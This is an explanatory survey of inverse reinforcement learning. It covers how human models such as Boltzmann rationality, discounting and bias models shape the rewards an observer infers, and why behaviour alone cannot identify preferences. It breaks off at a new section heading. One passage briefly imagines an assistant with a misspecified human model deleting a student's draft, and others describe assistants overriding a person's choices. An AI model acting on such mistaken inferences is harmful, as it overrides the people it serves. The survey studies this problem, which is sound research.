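# Learned models of human behaviour for inferring what people want

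## What a human model does in reward inference

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what people want from what they do. An observer, usually a computer program, sees many choices, such as a commuter taking the longer road every morning or a shopper putting one brand back and picking up another, and tries to infer the preferences behind them. Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the problem because people find it hard to write down their preferences in a form a machine can use. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives an example from earlier work, teaching a robot to scramble an egg. Nobody knows offhand what numerical score would teach the robot to do this, but plenty of people could show it how.

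What people do is only a rough guide to what they want. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The sensible explanation is that the student misjudged how long the work would take, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. An observer who took every action as deliberate would have to conclude instead that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. To avoid that mistake, the observer needs a *human model*, an account of how a person's wants turn into actions, including mistaken ones. Researchers can write the model by hand, or they can fit a neural network or another flexible method to records of what people did. Either way, the observer then uses the model to infer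 wants from actions, and errors in the model can cause errors in the inferred wants.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

IRL uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the person is in a *state* s, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, and chooses an *action* a. The world then moves to a new state, perhaps partly by chance. A *reward function* r gives a number for how good each state or action is for the person. When the observer does not know that function, researchers write it with adjustable parameters θ. For a driver, θ might be the weights on travel time, hills and scenery. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

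Rewards arrive over time, so the person has to trade early ones against late ones. The standard device is a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of waiting; at γ = 1, waiting costs nothing. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies two steps off counts as 8.1 now. The *Q-value* of an action is the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of everything that follows if the person chooses well from then on:

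Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the expected value, in the next state, of the best action there)

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. It reverses reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for the policy with the highest total reward.

### Choosing the reward that best explains the actions

The early algorithms in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and searched for reward functions that would make it so. Too many reward functions do, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and therefore fits anything a person could do. Because behaviour alone cannot determine the reward, Ng and Russell used heuristics to choose among the candidates, such as preferring the reward function under which the observed policy most outperforms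 the alternatives.

Later work mostly replaced optimality with probability. The human model now supplies a number π(a|s, θ): how likely the person would be to take action a in state s if their reward parameters were θ. Given n recorded state-action pairs, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ under which the recorded actions were most probable. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, write it as

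θ̂ = the θ that minimises −(1/n) Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, θ)

The quantity on the right is the average *negative log-likelihood*, a measure of prediction error in units called nats; lower is better. In the basic version of the search, the program guesses a θ and solves the decision problem for that guess to get the Q-values. The human model turns the Q-values into action probabilities, which the program scores against the recorded actions before it adjusts θ and repeats the process. Solving the decision problem takes the most computation because the program must do it again for every new guess, and Rawat and Rust devote much of their survey to ways around this. With enough engineering, the approach can handle very large problems. The largest published application they know of, built on Google Maps data, fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes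 by 16 to 24 percent.

The Bayesian form keeps a whole probability distribution over reward functions where maximum likelihood keeps a single best guess. The observer begins with a prior p(θ), which expresses what rewards seemed plausible before any data came in, and updates it on the demonstrations D:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) × p(θ)

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir derived a posterior over reward functions for a person whose policy stays fixed over time, so that the probabilities of separate actions multiply. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly except in small problems, so they sampled from it with a random walk through the space of reward functions, which needs only the ratio of posterior probabilities at neighbouring points. They also proved that a machine that must act while uncertain about the reward minimises its expected loss by planning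 for the average reward function under the posterior. They tested the method in simulations with two imperfect demonstrators, a learner stopped before it reached the optimal policy and an agent that looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. Their estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm.

Both forms are in current use. Hong and colleagues use maximum likelihood because it works better on high-dimensional problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the posterior and uses it to choose the starting situation for the next demonstration. In both forms, the human model supplies the likelihood, written as π(a|s, θ) in one formula and p(D|θ) in the other. The prior can shift the inferred reward when data are scarce, but only the human model connects an action to a reward.

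### Boltzmann rationality

The human model that researchers reach for first is *Boltzmann rationality*. It makes the probability of an action rise exponentially with its value:

π(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

The sum runs over every action a′ available in the state. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best one. At β = 1, with two options whose values differ by 1, the person takes the better one 73 percent of the time. If the values differ by 3, this rises to 95 percent. Mistakes are random, and those that lose a lot of value are rare.

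*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that most IRL algorithms assume optimal behaviour, Boltzmann rationality, or a closely related model based on entropy. Boltzmann rationality is needed partly because a strictly optimal model gives probability zero to any suboptimal action, so one slip by the person rules out their true reward function. Boltzmann rationality gives every action some probability, so the observer can attribute a slip to chance. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) formalises this intuition, proving that the optimality assumption tolerates no error in the human model, while the Boltzmann assumption tolerates many kinds.

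Economists also derive this formula, from quite different assumptions. They suppose that each option carries a private bonus or penalty that the chooser can see and the observer cannot. If those hidden amounts follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, then a chooser who always takes the best option will look to the observer exactly like a Boltzmann chooser. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that this assumption is made for computational convenience. It is restrictive, but it gives a closed formula, whereas the more natural choice of a normal distribution does not and would take considerable computation to approximate.

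In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) also derive the Boltzmann distribution, starting from *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. Suppose the observer knows only that the person's choices earn, on average, ε less than the best available. Many patterns of choice fit that description. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the observer picks the most spread-out one because it adds no further information. That pattern is the Boltzmann distribution, with a β that falls as ε grows. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) had already applied the same principle to whole sequences of decisions in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with noisy driving data in mind. A short abstract by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey under the same title describes fitting the method to more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from Pittsburgh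 taxis and using the result to recommend routes that include some of the drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic.

These derivations support the formula less than their number suggests. The entropy argument justifies it as a way of expressing ignorance about a person's mistakes, but gives no reason to think that real mistakes are distributed this way. Somebody who always errs in the same direction can have the same average shortfall ε while behaving quite differently from what the formula predicts. The economists' argument assumes that the chooser never makes mistakes and that the observer is missing information. This difference matters little for prediction but a good deal when a machine has to decide whether to overrule the choice.

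The better argument for Boltzmann rationality as the default is its record. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several studies in which the model predicted human actions well or supported accurate learning from human demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues show that it also applies to other kinds of evidence. For example, a person who switches a robot off has in effect chosen that over letting it continue, and the same formula treats that choice as evidence about the reward. However, in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), Laidlaw and Dragan found environments in which Boltzmann rationality predicted people no better than random guessing, because people deviated from the best policy consistently over time, not randomly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the formula is useful but argues that accurate inference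 of human values needs richer models of limited rationality.

### A snack now or a meal later

A small example shows how much the human model contributes to the answer. A person can have a snack now, which is worth 1 to them, or wait three steps for a meal, which is worth θ. The true value of θ is 4. The person, however, plans with a discount factor of 0.5, so at the moment of choosing the meal counts for only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.5. With Boltzmann noise of strength β = 1, the probability of choosing the meal is

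exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + exp(1)) = 0.378

An observer watches the person make this choice many times and sees them wait for the meal in 37.8 percent of cases. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the value of the meal minus the value of the snack equals the natural logarithm of the odds of waiting. The logarithm of 0.378/0.622 is about −0.5, so the observer infers that the meal is worth half a unit less than the snack at the moment of choice.

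The estimate of θ depends on what the observer believes about discounting. An observer who assumes that the person does not discount solves θ − 1 = −0.5, gets θ = 0.5, and concludes that the person likes the snack twice as much as the meal. An observer who knows that the discount factor is 0.5 solves θ/8 − 1 = −0.5 and recovers θ = 4. The two fitted models predict the same choice frequency and have the same average negative log-likelihood, 0.663 nats, so more data of this kind would never show which one is wrong.

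The Bayesian version goes wrong just as quickly. Suppose both observers start with equal odds on θ = 4 and θ = 0.5, and the person takes the snack once. For the observer who knows about the discounting, this is weak evidence, and the probability of θ = 4 falls from 50 to 46 percent. The observer who assumes no discounting expects someone with θ = 4 to take the snack less than 5 percent of the time, so for this observer the probability of θ = 4 falls to 7 percent.

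*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that none of the standard human models is robust to a wrong discount factor. The proof assumes little about how the person chooses, so it probably applies to new models too.

### Clones, reward-conditioned policies and planners

Since a wrong assumption about discounting can do this much damage, one option is to learn the human model from data and assume as little as possible. "Learned human model" can mean three different things, though, and one of them doesn't help infer a reward.

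The simplest human model is a *policy clone*, π(a|s), a program trained on pairs of situations and actions to predict what the person will do next. Researchers call this behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning. It needs no theory of what the person wants. In the example of the snack and the meal, a perfect clone is one number, 0.378.

A *reward-conditioned policy*, π(a|s, θ), also takes the person's goal or reward, θ, as an input. In the example, it is a curve showing how the chance of choosing the meal depends on how much the meal is worth to the person. An observer can invert the policy by finding where the curve's height is 0.378 and reading off θ. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that any reward-conditioned human model can be inverted in this way.

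A *planner*, D(environment, reward), also takes the environment as an input, and it outputs a complete policy. Shah and colleagues assume that the demonstrator has a fixed way of planning, biases included, and applies it to any environment and reward. They represent the planner with a neural network. To infer a reward, they hold the network's weights fixed and adjust the input reward until the output policy matches the observed one.

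| Kind of model | Inputs | Snack-and-meal version, P(meal) | Inverts to a reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy clone | state | 0.378 | No |
| Reward-conditioned policy | state, θ | 1 / (1 + exp(1 − θ/8)) | Yes |
| Planner | environment (here the delay d), reward θ | 1 / (1 + exp(1 − 0.5ᵈ θ)) | Yes |

Boltzmann rationality is a hand-written planner in this sense, with β and γ as its only adjustable parts.

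A clone can still play a part in reward inference. Hotz and Miller's method, well known in economics, first estimates the policy directly from the data, which produces a clone without assuming anything about preferences, and then solves for the reward. Rawat and Rust explain that because of the first step, the program doesn't have to solve the planning problem again for every guess at θ. But the second step still requires a human model, again the Boltzmann formula, because the clone only stands in for the raw data and doesn't explain them.

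A clone needs only records of what people did, but a model that also takes θ as an input has to learn how behaviour changes with θ. This requires either examples in which somebody knows what the people were trying to achieve or an assumption that replaces that knowledge.

### Why copying the person is not enough

A behavioural clone is enough for some tasks. To avoid a pedestrian, a car needs to predict where they will step next but doesn't need a model of why they are crossing the road. Imitation learning has worked well for predicting drivers, pedestrians and arm movements, though Laidlaw and Dragan note that it needs a lot of data from the specific environment and may not transfer to another.

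The usual reason for preferring to infer a reward is that it remains useful when the environment changes. Ramachandran and Amir call the reward function the most succinct and transferable description of a task, since a machine that has it can compute a new policy for a new environment. Hong and colleagues similarly say that the observer infers a reward because it does not know in advance where it will have to act. Rawat and Rust give an example from economic policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over the years, so past behaviour offers almost no direct evidence of what drivers would do under a lower tax. By estimating drivers' preferences, economists could simulate other tax policies, and they found that a lower tax on cars combined with a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off.

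Another problem with copying a person's behaviour, even if the environment never changes, is that the assistant also copies their mistakes. An assistant that cloned the student described by Shah and colleagues would, like the student, start the paper too late. To do better, it has to know that the student wanted to finish on time.

Suppose an assistant chooses between the snack and the meal on the person's behalf, and the true rewards are 4 for the meal and 1 for the snack. An assistant that runs the clone picks the meal 37.8 percent of the time and gets the person an average reward of 2.13, the same as they would get alone. An assistant that has inferred θ = 4 always waits for the meal and gets them 4. But an assistant that has inferred θ = 0.5 always takes the snack and gets them 1, less than half of what they would average alone. So inferring a reward with a bad human model can be worse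 than not inferring one at all. Shah and colleagues imagine the same failure in the student's case, where a system that attributed the late nights to a preference for short-term pleasure might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

The person's steep discounting could be a mistake or part of what they want, and their choices would look the same in either case. The analysis above treats it as a mistake, which belongs in the planner and which a good assistant should correct. But perhaps a meal three steps away matters to them only an eighth as much as a meal now. Then the snack is the right choice, and an assistant that tries to correct it gets in their way.

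## Why predicting behaviour perfectly does not reveal the reward

Even an observer who can predict everything a person would do in every situation cannot tell the person's mistakes from their preferences from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that working out what the person wants requires an extra assumption, which no amount of observation can supply.

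### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows how the environment works and already knows the person's whole policy π, so watching for longer would add nothing. The observer still has to split the policy into a planner p and a reward function R, so that applying the planner to the reward gives back the policy, p(R) = π. Any pair that does this is *compatible* with the person's behaviour.

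Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof uses a planner that outputs the policy π no matter what reward it receives. Such a planner exists for any reward function R, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function.

They then build three compatible pairs that are implausible descriptions of a person. The first combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere, so the person wants nothing. The second gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the action with the largest immediate reward. This person never makes a mistake, because all they want is to do what they do. The third negates that reward and uses a planner that minimises immediate reward, so the person always does what they would most like to avoid. The same reversal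 works on any compatible pair, since a planner that minimises the negated reward behaves just like one that maximises the original. On the podcast AXRP (2020), the host put this case to Rohin Shah, who led the paper about the procrastinating student. Shah agreed that without further assumptions, a perfect optimiser can't be distinguished from someone who is perfectly bad at pursuing the opposite goal.

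In the example of the snack and the meal, the observer sees only that the person waits for the meal 37.8 percent of the time. Many combinations of rewards and discounting would produce that percentage. The last column of the table shows what an assistant would choose if it accepted the inferred rewards and didn't discount.

| Planner | Rewards (snack, meal) | P(meal) | Assistant picks |
|---|---|---|---|
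| Boltzmann, discount factor 0.5 (the truth) | 1, 4 | 0.378 | meal |
| Boltzmann, no discounting | 1, 0.5 | 0.378 | snack |
| Boltzmann minimiser, no discounting | −1, −0.5 | 0.378 | meal |
| Boltzmann minimiser, discount factor 0.5 | −1, −4 | 0.378 | snack |
| Ignores the reward | anything | 0.378 | either |

A Boltzmann minimiser chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(−Q). With rewards of −1 and −0.5, it waits with probability exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + exp(1)), which is 0.378 again. An assistant that modelled the person as an undiscounted minimiser would, only by luck, serve them well here.

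Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. For example, doubling every reward does not change how the person ranks outcomes. Other ambiguities disappear once the observer sees the person in a new environment. If the meal were available at once, someone with θ = 4 would take it 95 percent of the time, while the undiscounted pair with θ = 0.5 would still predict 37.8 percent, so changing the delay distinguishes the two. But it cannot rule out the minimiser with discount factor 0.5, which matches the true pair at every delay. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that observing the person in more environments cannot resolve this kind of ambiguity. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever an assistant decides to do, some reward function consistent with the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

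### Whether simplicity picks out the true pair

That theorem alone is little cause for concern, because data never narrow the possible scientific theories to one either, and scientists manage by preferring simple ones. The paper also claims, more surprisingly, that preferring simple explanations does not work for inferring rewards from behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They argue that a short program can recover the policy π from the simplest compatible pair by running its planner on its reward. Another short program can then build any of the three absurd pairs from π, since each needs little more than a copy of π and an instruction such as "take the largest". The shortest program for each absurd pair is therefore at most a small constant c longer than the one for the simplest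 pair, so a preference for short programs cannot do much to exclude the absurd pairs.

The size of c depends on the programming language. A contrived language could store the true pair as the symbol 0 and make every other pair enormously long, and the claim would then be false. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like applying a function or flipping a sign take little code. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but the languages people program in easily qualify.

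That shows only that the absurd pairs are simple. The argument also depends on the true pair being appreciably more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture. One reason they give is that the true pair implies how far the person falls short of their own best in every situation. For example, in anchoring, an irrelevant number such as the last digits of a social security number shifts what people will pay for goods. A true account would have to include how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd pairs contain no such detail, since their shortfall is the same in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people disagree about what counts as irrational, both across and within cultures, and that thousands of years of work on human rationality have not produced a simple recipe for inferring wants from behaviour.

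These reasons are not a proof, because a complicated pair can still be the shortest way to specify a complicated policy. If the brain runs something like a planner on something like a reward, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain the true pair, and the absurd pairs would be slightly longer because they are built from it. How likely that is depends on how brains work, which the theorem doesn't cover.

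The minimiser is harder to dismiss because "take the largest" and "take the smallest" are equally long instructions, and a list of rewards is about as long with its signs reversed. So even if the conjecture is false, simplicity gives almost no reason to conclude that a person wants something rather than its exact opposite.

Changing the measure of complexity does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also penalise slow programs. The planner that ignores rewards still counts as simple, since it runs as fast as the policy itself. The planner that maximises "doing what I do" looks slow, because it has to run the policy once for every available action. They get around this by letting the planner read the reward function's source code and take a shortcut, but the fix is rather contrived and they only sketch the proof. Another suggestion is to require that the planner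 and the reward be about equally complex. That would exclude the three standard absurd planner-reward pairs, but not mixtures that use one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

### Why a more accurate model doesn't help

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related argument informally. In his "easy goal inference problem", the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers this problem wide open, even without any practical limits on data or computation.

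Machine learning normally makes progress by rewarding accuracy. Christiano argues that accuracy is the wrong standard here, because a perfectly accurate model only imitates the person, mistakes included. A prediction score does not indicate which parts of the person's behaviour to keep and which to discard. All the pairs in the table predict behaviour equally well, so lowering prediction error gives no basis for choosing between them.

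He is also pessimistic about finding the answer in the brain. He thinks the most likely single answer to what the brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by a person's values. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes attributing preferences to predict behaviour from attributing them to satisfy them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" treats something as an agent with beliefs and desires in order to predict it, and better predictions vindicate the description. Someone who attributes preferences in order to satisfy them can't check the description this way.

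### What economists can and cannot recover

Economists reached a similar conclusion while studying dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that estimates preferences from sequences of choices. They fix the planner in advance by assuming that people choose optimally and only look noisy because of hidden bonuses. This rules out planners that minimise reward, but Rawat and Rust explain that a policy still doesn't determine the reward function, the discount factor or the person's beliefs about what each action leads to. By their count, a problem with ten states and two actions has about 200 unknown numbers, most of them beliefs, and knowing the policy gives only ten.

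The policy does reveal differences in value between actions in the same state:

log( π(a|s) / π(a′|s) ) = β × ( Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) )

Inferring rewards from these differences requires further assumptions. An observer can always set the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability, which in the example gives −0.97 for waiting and −0.47 for the snack. These rewards fit the behaviour perfectly and make it optimal under the economists' model, but they only restate the behaviour.

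A subtler ambiguity is *potential shaping*. Choose any number h(s) for each state and replace the reward with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of h in the next state) − h(s)

The person's choices stay the same because h later takes back whatever it adds at one step. In the example, the observer could add 1 to the reward for starting to wait and subtract 8 from the meal. With a discount factor of 0.5, a loss of 8 three steps away cancels a gain of 1 now, so waiting is still worth 0.5 at the moment of choice and the person still waits 37.8 percent of the time. But two reward functions that predict the same behaviour in one environment can disagree badly in another. Suppose the rules change so that people can leave the queue. Someone already waiting has a meal worth 4 ahead of them under the true reward, but the altered reward makes that meal worth -4, so they should leave at once.

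Economists restore a unique answer by adding restrictions, each of which has a drawback. For beliefs, the usual restriction is *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, so researchers can estimate them from data. This assumption fits the procrastinating student badly, because the model would have to treat the student's mistaken forecast as a taste for missing deadlines. For the discount factor, researchers often assume a value. Abbring and Daljord, whose work Rawat and Rust survey, showed that data can determine it under rational expectations if the reward function satisfies certain further restrictions.

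Once beliefs and discounting are settled, rewards are commonly recovered either by assuming a reward formula with only a few adjustable parameters or by assuming that the reward of one action, the *anchor*, is already known in every state. A study of people reading serial fiction set the reward for quitting the story to zero. In the example of the snack and the meal, the anchor is the snack's known reward of 1. Rawat and Rust call assuming an anchor "far from innocuous". If the anchor is wrong, the model can fit behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards and the wrong predictions about a changed environment.

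More varied data can replace some of these assumptions. Cao and colleagues proved that watching the same person in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the reward up to a constant. Researchers can also assume the reward and infer the person's beliefs instead. Anderson and colleagues reasonably assumed that professional tennis servers want to win the game, which let them estimate what servers believe about where to aim.

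### When the observer knows the bias exactly

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that knowing a person's biases is not enough, in general, to infer the reward from their behaviour.

Behavioural research suggests that people discount *hyperbolically*, giving a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how impatient they are. Unlike discounting by a constant factor γ, this can make people change their minds just because time has passed. In Skalse and Abate's example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit afterwards has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the plan to join and then exercise is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going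 home looks better. A *resolute* person sticks to the plan and exercises, a *naive* person joins and then goes home, and a *sophisticated* person foresees the reversal and never joins.

Skalse and Abate build a Boltzmann version of each and ask what an observer with unlimited data could learn. For the naive and sophisticated versions, they prove that behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. Their second result covers all three versions and matters more for an assistant. If the assistant plans with ordinary discounting at some factor γ, and the person weighs the next step against the present differently, then for any reward function there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour in the person but has a different best policy for the assistant. This holds in nearly every environment where episodes must end within a fixed number of steps.

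The assistant knows that the person's discount factor is 0.5 and wants to choose for them without discounting. Under the true reward, waiting brings 4 and the snack brings 1, so the assistant waits. Under the altered reward, waiting brings 1 at the start and −4 at the end, a total of −3, so the assistant takes the snack. The person behaves identically under both rewards, so the ambiguity is harmless as long as the assistant discounts in the same way. It starts to matter once the assistant tries to correct the bias.

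The theorem covers a single environment and allows any reward function. An observer who could assume that nothing pleasant happens when a person joins a queue would recover θ = 4. So knowing the bias helps a good deal, but only together with some knowledge of the reward.

### Combining several imperfect people

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps every reward function the evidence allows instead of finding a single one. An observer watches several people who pursue the same reward function with varying skill. For each person, the observer sets a bound ε on how much reward they lose compared with the best policy, then keeps only the reward functions under which every person stays within their bound.

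In a simplified version of the example, someone who waits 37.8 percent of the time when θ = 4 loses 1.87 on average, so the observer must declare a bound of at least 1.87. With that bound, every θ from about −4 to 4 remains possible, which tells the observer little. If the observer adds a second person, who waits 90 percent of the time and has a bound of 0.3, only values from about 0.67 to 4 remain possible. This rules out the false answer θ = 0.5, even though neither person chose perfectly.

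Kim and colleagues prove that the set of surviving rewards never grows as people are added, and that it can come close to the set that an optimal demonstrator would leave. One guarantee requires some mixture of the observed people to behave nearly optimally. Another holds without such a mixture if people's mistakes differ enough that each wrong reward violates at least one person's bound. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which two standard methods, maximum entropy and learning from rankings, keep a fixed error while their own method can become arbitrarily accurate.

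All of this depends on the bounds being correct. If the observer had set a bound of 0.5 for the impatient person, they would have ruled out the true reward at the start. Behaviour can't supply the bounds, because a person's loss depends on the reward the observer is trying to find. Even with correct bounds, the observer can at best narrow the possibilities to a set of rewards, which always includes one that is the same everywhere, so they need another rule to choose among them.

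### Assumptions that break the tie

Every solution to this problem adds something to the record of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these additions *normative assumptions* when they concern which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, because observation cannot establish them. They compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be. Some of the assumptions in use are normative in this sense, while researchers can partly test others.

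Near-optimality, the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want, is normative. It rules out the determined minimiser and the planner that ignores rewards, but not the person who wants only to do what they do, since that person is perfectly rational. It can also mislead. In the example, the person chooses the better option less than half the time, so an observer who insisted that people do better than chance would have to reject θ = 4. The assumption is safer when it is applied to many situations together. The same person takes the meal 73 percent of the time when it is one step away and 95 percent of the time when it is available immediately.

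In known-reward tasks, the observer already knows what the person is after, as in a game of chess or an experiment that pays for correct answers. Only the planner is unknown, so the observer can learn it by learning to predict the person's behaviour. Researchers can partly check that they have the right reward, for example by raising the payment and seeing whether people try harder, but they still have to judge whether the payment is all people care about.

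What an observer learns about planning from chess applies to other tasks only if people plan the same way in them. This assumption of *one planner shared across tasks* is the most testable of the group, because an observer can fit the planner on some tasks and predict behaviour on others. In the example, the observer could reject θ = 0.5 because a single discount factor has to explain choices at every delay. Such tests cannot determine the sign of the reward, however, because a planner that minimises the negated reward passes them all. Shah and colleagues tried both known rewards and near-optimality alongside a shared planner.

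Asking people what they want does not by itself reveal the reward, because speech is behaviour too and the complete policy already includes everything the person would say. Statements help the observer choose between rewards that fit the policy equally well only if the observer assumes that people are sincere and know what they want. Researchers can test whether the answers are stable, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of the questions can change what people say about their own values, and that people tend to overlook their own biases. Whether a stable answer describes the person's real preference is again a normative question.

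Looking inside the person's head might also reveal the reward, but nobody has labels for the parts of a brain like the variable names in a computer program. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob, and decides to call. She may want the money and judge her chances by her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge her chances by his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but in this hand both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, her code could show which reward she had, provided that a variable called "probability of winning" really stood for that.

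*Future directions for ambitious value learning* mentions the more direct option of replacing the unknown planner with a specific model of the mistakes people make.

### Whether the problem matters in practice

A sensible reply to the theorem is that nobody tries to infer wants from behaviour alone. People constantly attribute goals to each other and often agree, and a machine could be given the same background assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann accept the premise. They take the agreement as evidence that people share normative assumptions, and they hope that a small set of these, plus enough data, will be sufficient. The disagreement is about how small the set can be. Ruling out the three absurd pairs requires almost no assumptions, but many less absurd pairs remain, including one in which the person likes snacks better than meals.

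Field experiments cited by Rawat and Rust give the optimists some support. Researchers estimated preferences from a control group and then accurately predicted how a treatment group would behave under different conditions. A reward distorted by potential shaping would often have mispredicted the treatment group. Rawat and Rust also report that some predictions about new environments are the same for every reward function that fits the data, so the ambiguity doesn't affect those predictions. But these are all successes at predicting behaviour, and a model that assumes people minimise the negated reward would have predicted it equally well.

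How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate note that a system meant only to imitate people can use any reward that produces the right behaviour, but a system meant to serve their preferences needs the real one. Christiano thinks a simple model of human error is enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, because people act fairly sensibly in them. He doubts that it will be enough for designing a city or running a company, where people make mistakes that no simple error model describes and where a machine that outperformed them would be most useful.

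## Bias models written by hand

To write a bias into a human model, researchers usually take a planner that chooses perfectly and change one part of its calculation. The perfect planner uses the *Bellman equation*, which is the earlier formula for Q-values with the best action already chosen:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P gives the probability of each. A program starts with a value of zero for every state and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, wrote a bias into each part of the equation.

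| Part of the equation | What replaces it | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| max | an average weighted by exp(βQ) | random mistakes (Boltzmann) |
| P | Pⁿ, rescaled to add up to 1 | overconfidence about outcomes if n > 1, underconfidence if n < 1 |
| P | P × exp(ω(r + γV)), rescaled | optimism if ω > 0, pessimism if ω < 0 |
| r | log(1 + gain), or −c × log(1 + loss) | dulled sensitivity to large amounts; loss aversion if c > 1 |
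| r + γV | the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV | judging an experience by its best moment |
| γ | a smaller γ | myopia that sets in gradually |
| repeating until the values settle | stopping after h rounds | myopia with a sharp cut-off |
| r + γV | (r + V) / (1 + kV) | hyperbolic discounting |

The two changes to P alter what the person believes. If an action works 80 percent of the time, someone with n = 2 plans as if it worked 94 percent of the time, and someone with n = 0.5 plans as if it worked 67 percent of the time. The logarithms in the fourth row change how the person values risk. They make a sure gain of 5 more attractive than an even chance of gaining 10. With c = 2, a coin flip to win or lose 10 feels like a gain of 2.4 against a loss of 4.8.

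A sharp horizon can make it impossible to infer a reward from a person's choices. Suppose the person choosing between the snack and the meal looks only three steps ahead, counting the present one. The meal arrives just after that, so waiting seems worthless to them, and with β = 1 they wait 27 percent of the time whatever θ is. Even an observer who knows all this learns nothing from their choices about how much they like the meal.

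### Hyperbolic discounters who do and don't see it coming

Because hyperbolic discounters can change their minds, as in the gym example, their model also has to include how they predict their own later choices. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, handled this by adding the delay d, counted from the moment of planning, to the value calculation:

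EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

U is the reward, k is the person's impatience as before, and a′ is the action they expect to take next. Naive people predict a′ with delay d + 1, as if their later self would weigh everything the way they do today. Sophisticated people predict it with the delay reset to zero.

With k = 7/3, a meal worth 4 that is three steps away counts for 4/(1 + 7) = 0.5, so a hyperbolic discounter also waits 37.8 percent of the time. But one step before the counter, the snack counts for 0.3 and the meal for 0.39, so the person sets out intending to wait and changes their mind on arrival. Someone with a constant discount factor of 0.5 values the snack twice as much as the meal from any distance.

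"Hyperbolic" can refer to more than one equation. Chan and colleagues use a version from earlier work in which a reward R that is t steps away is worth R/(1 + ktR), so large rewards lose value proportionally faster than small ones. At k = 1, the distant meal is worth 0.31 in their version and 1 in the equation above.

### Inferring tastes, beliefs and biases together

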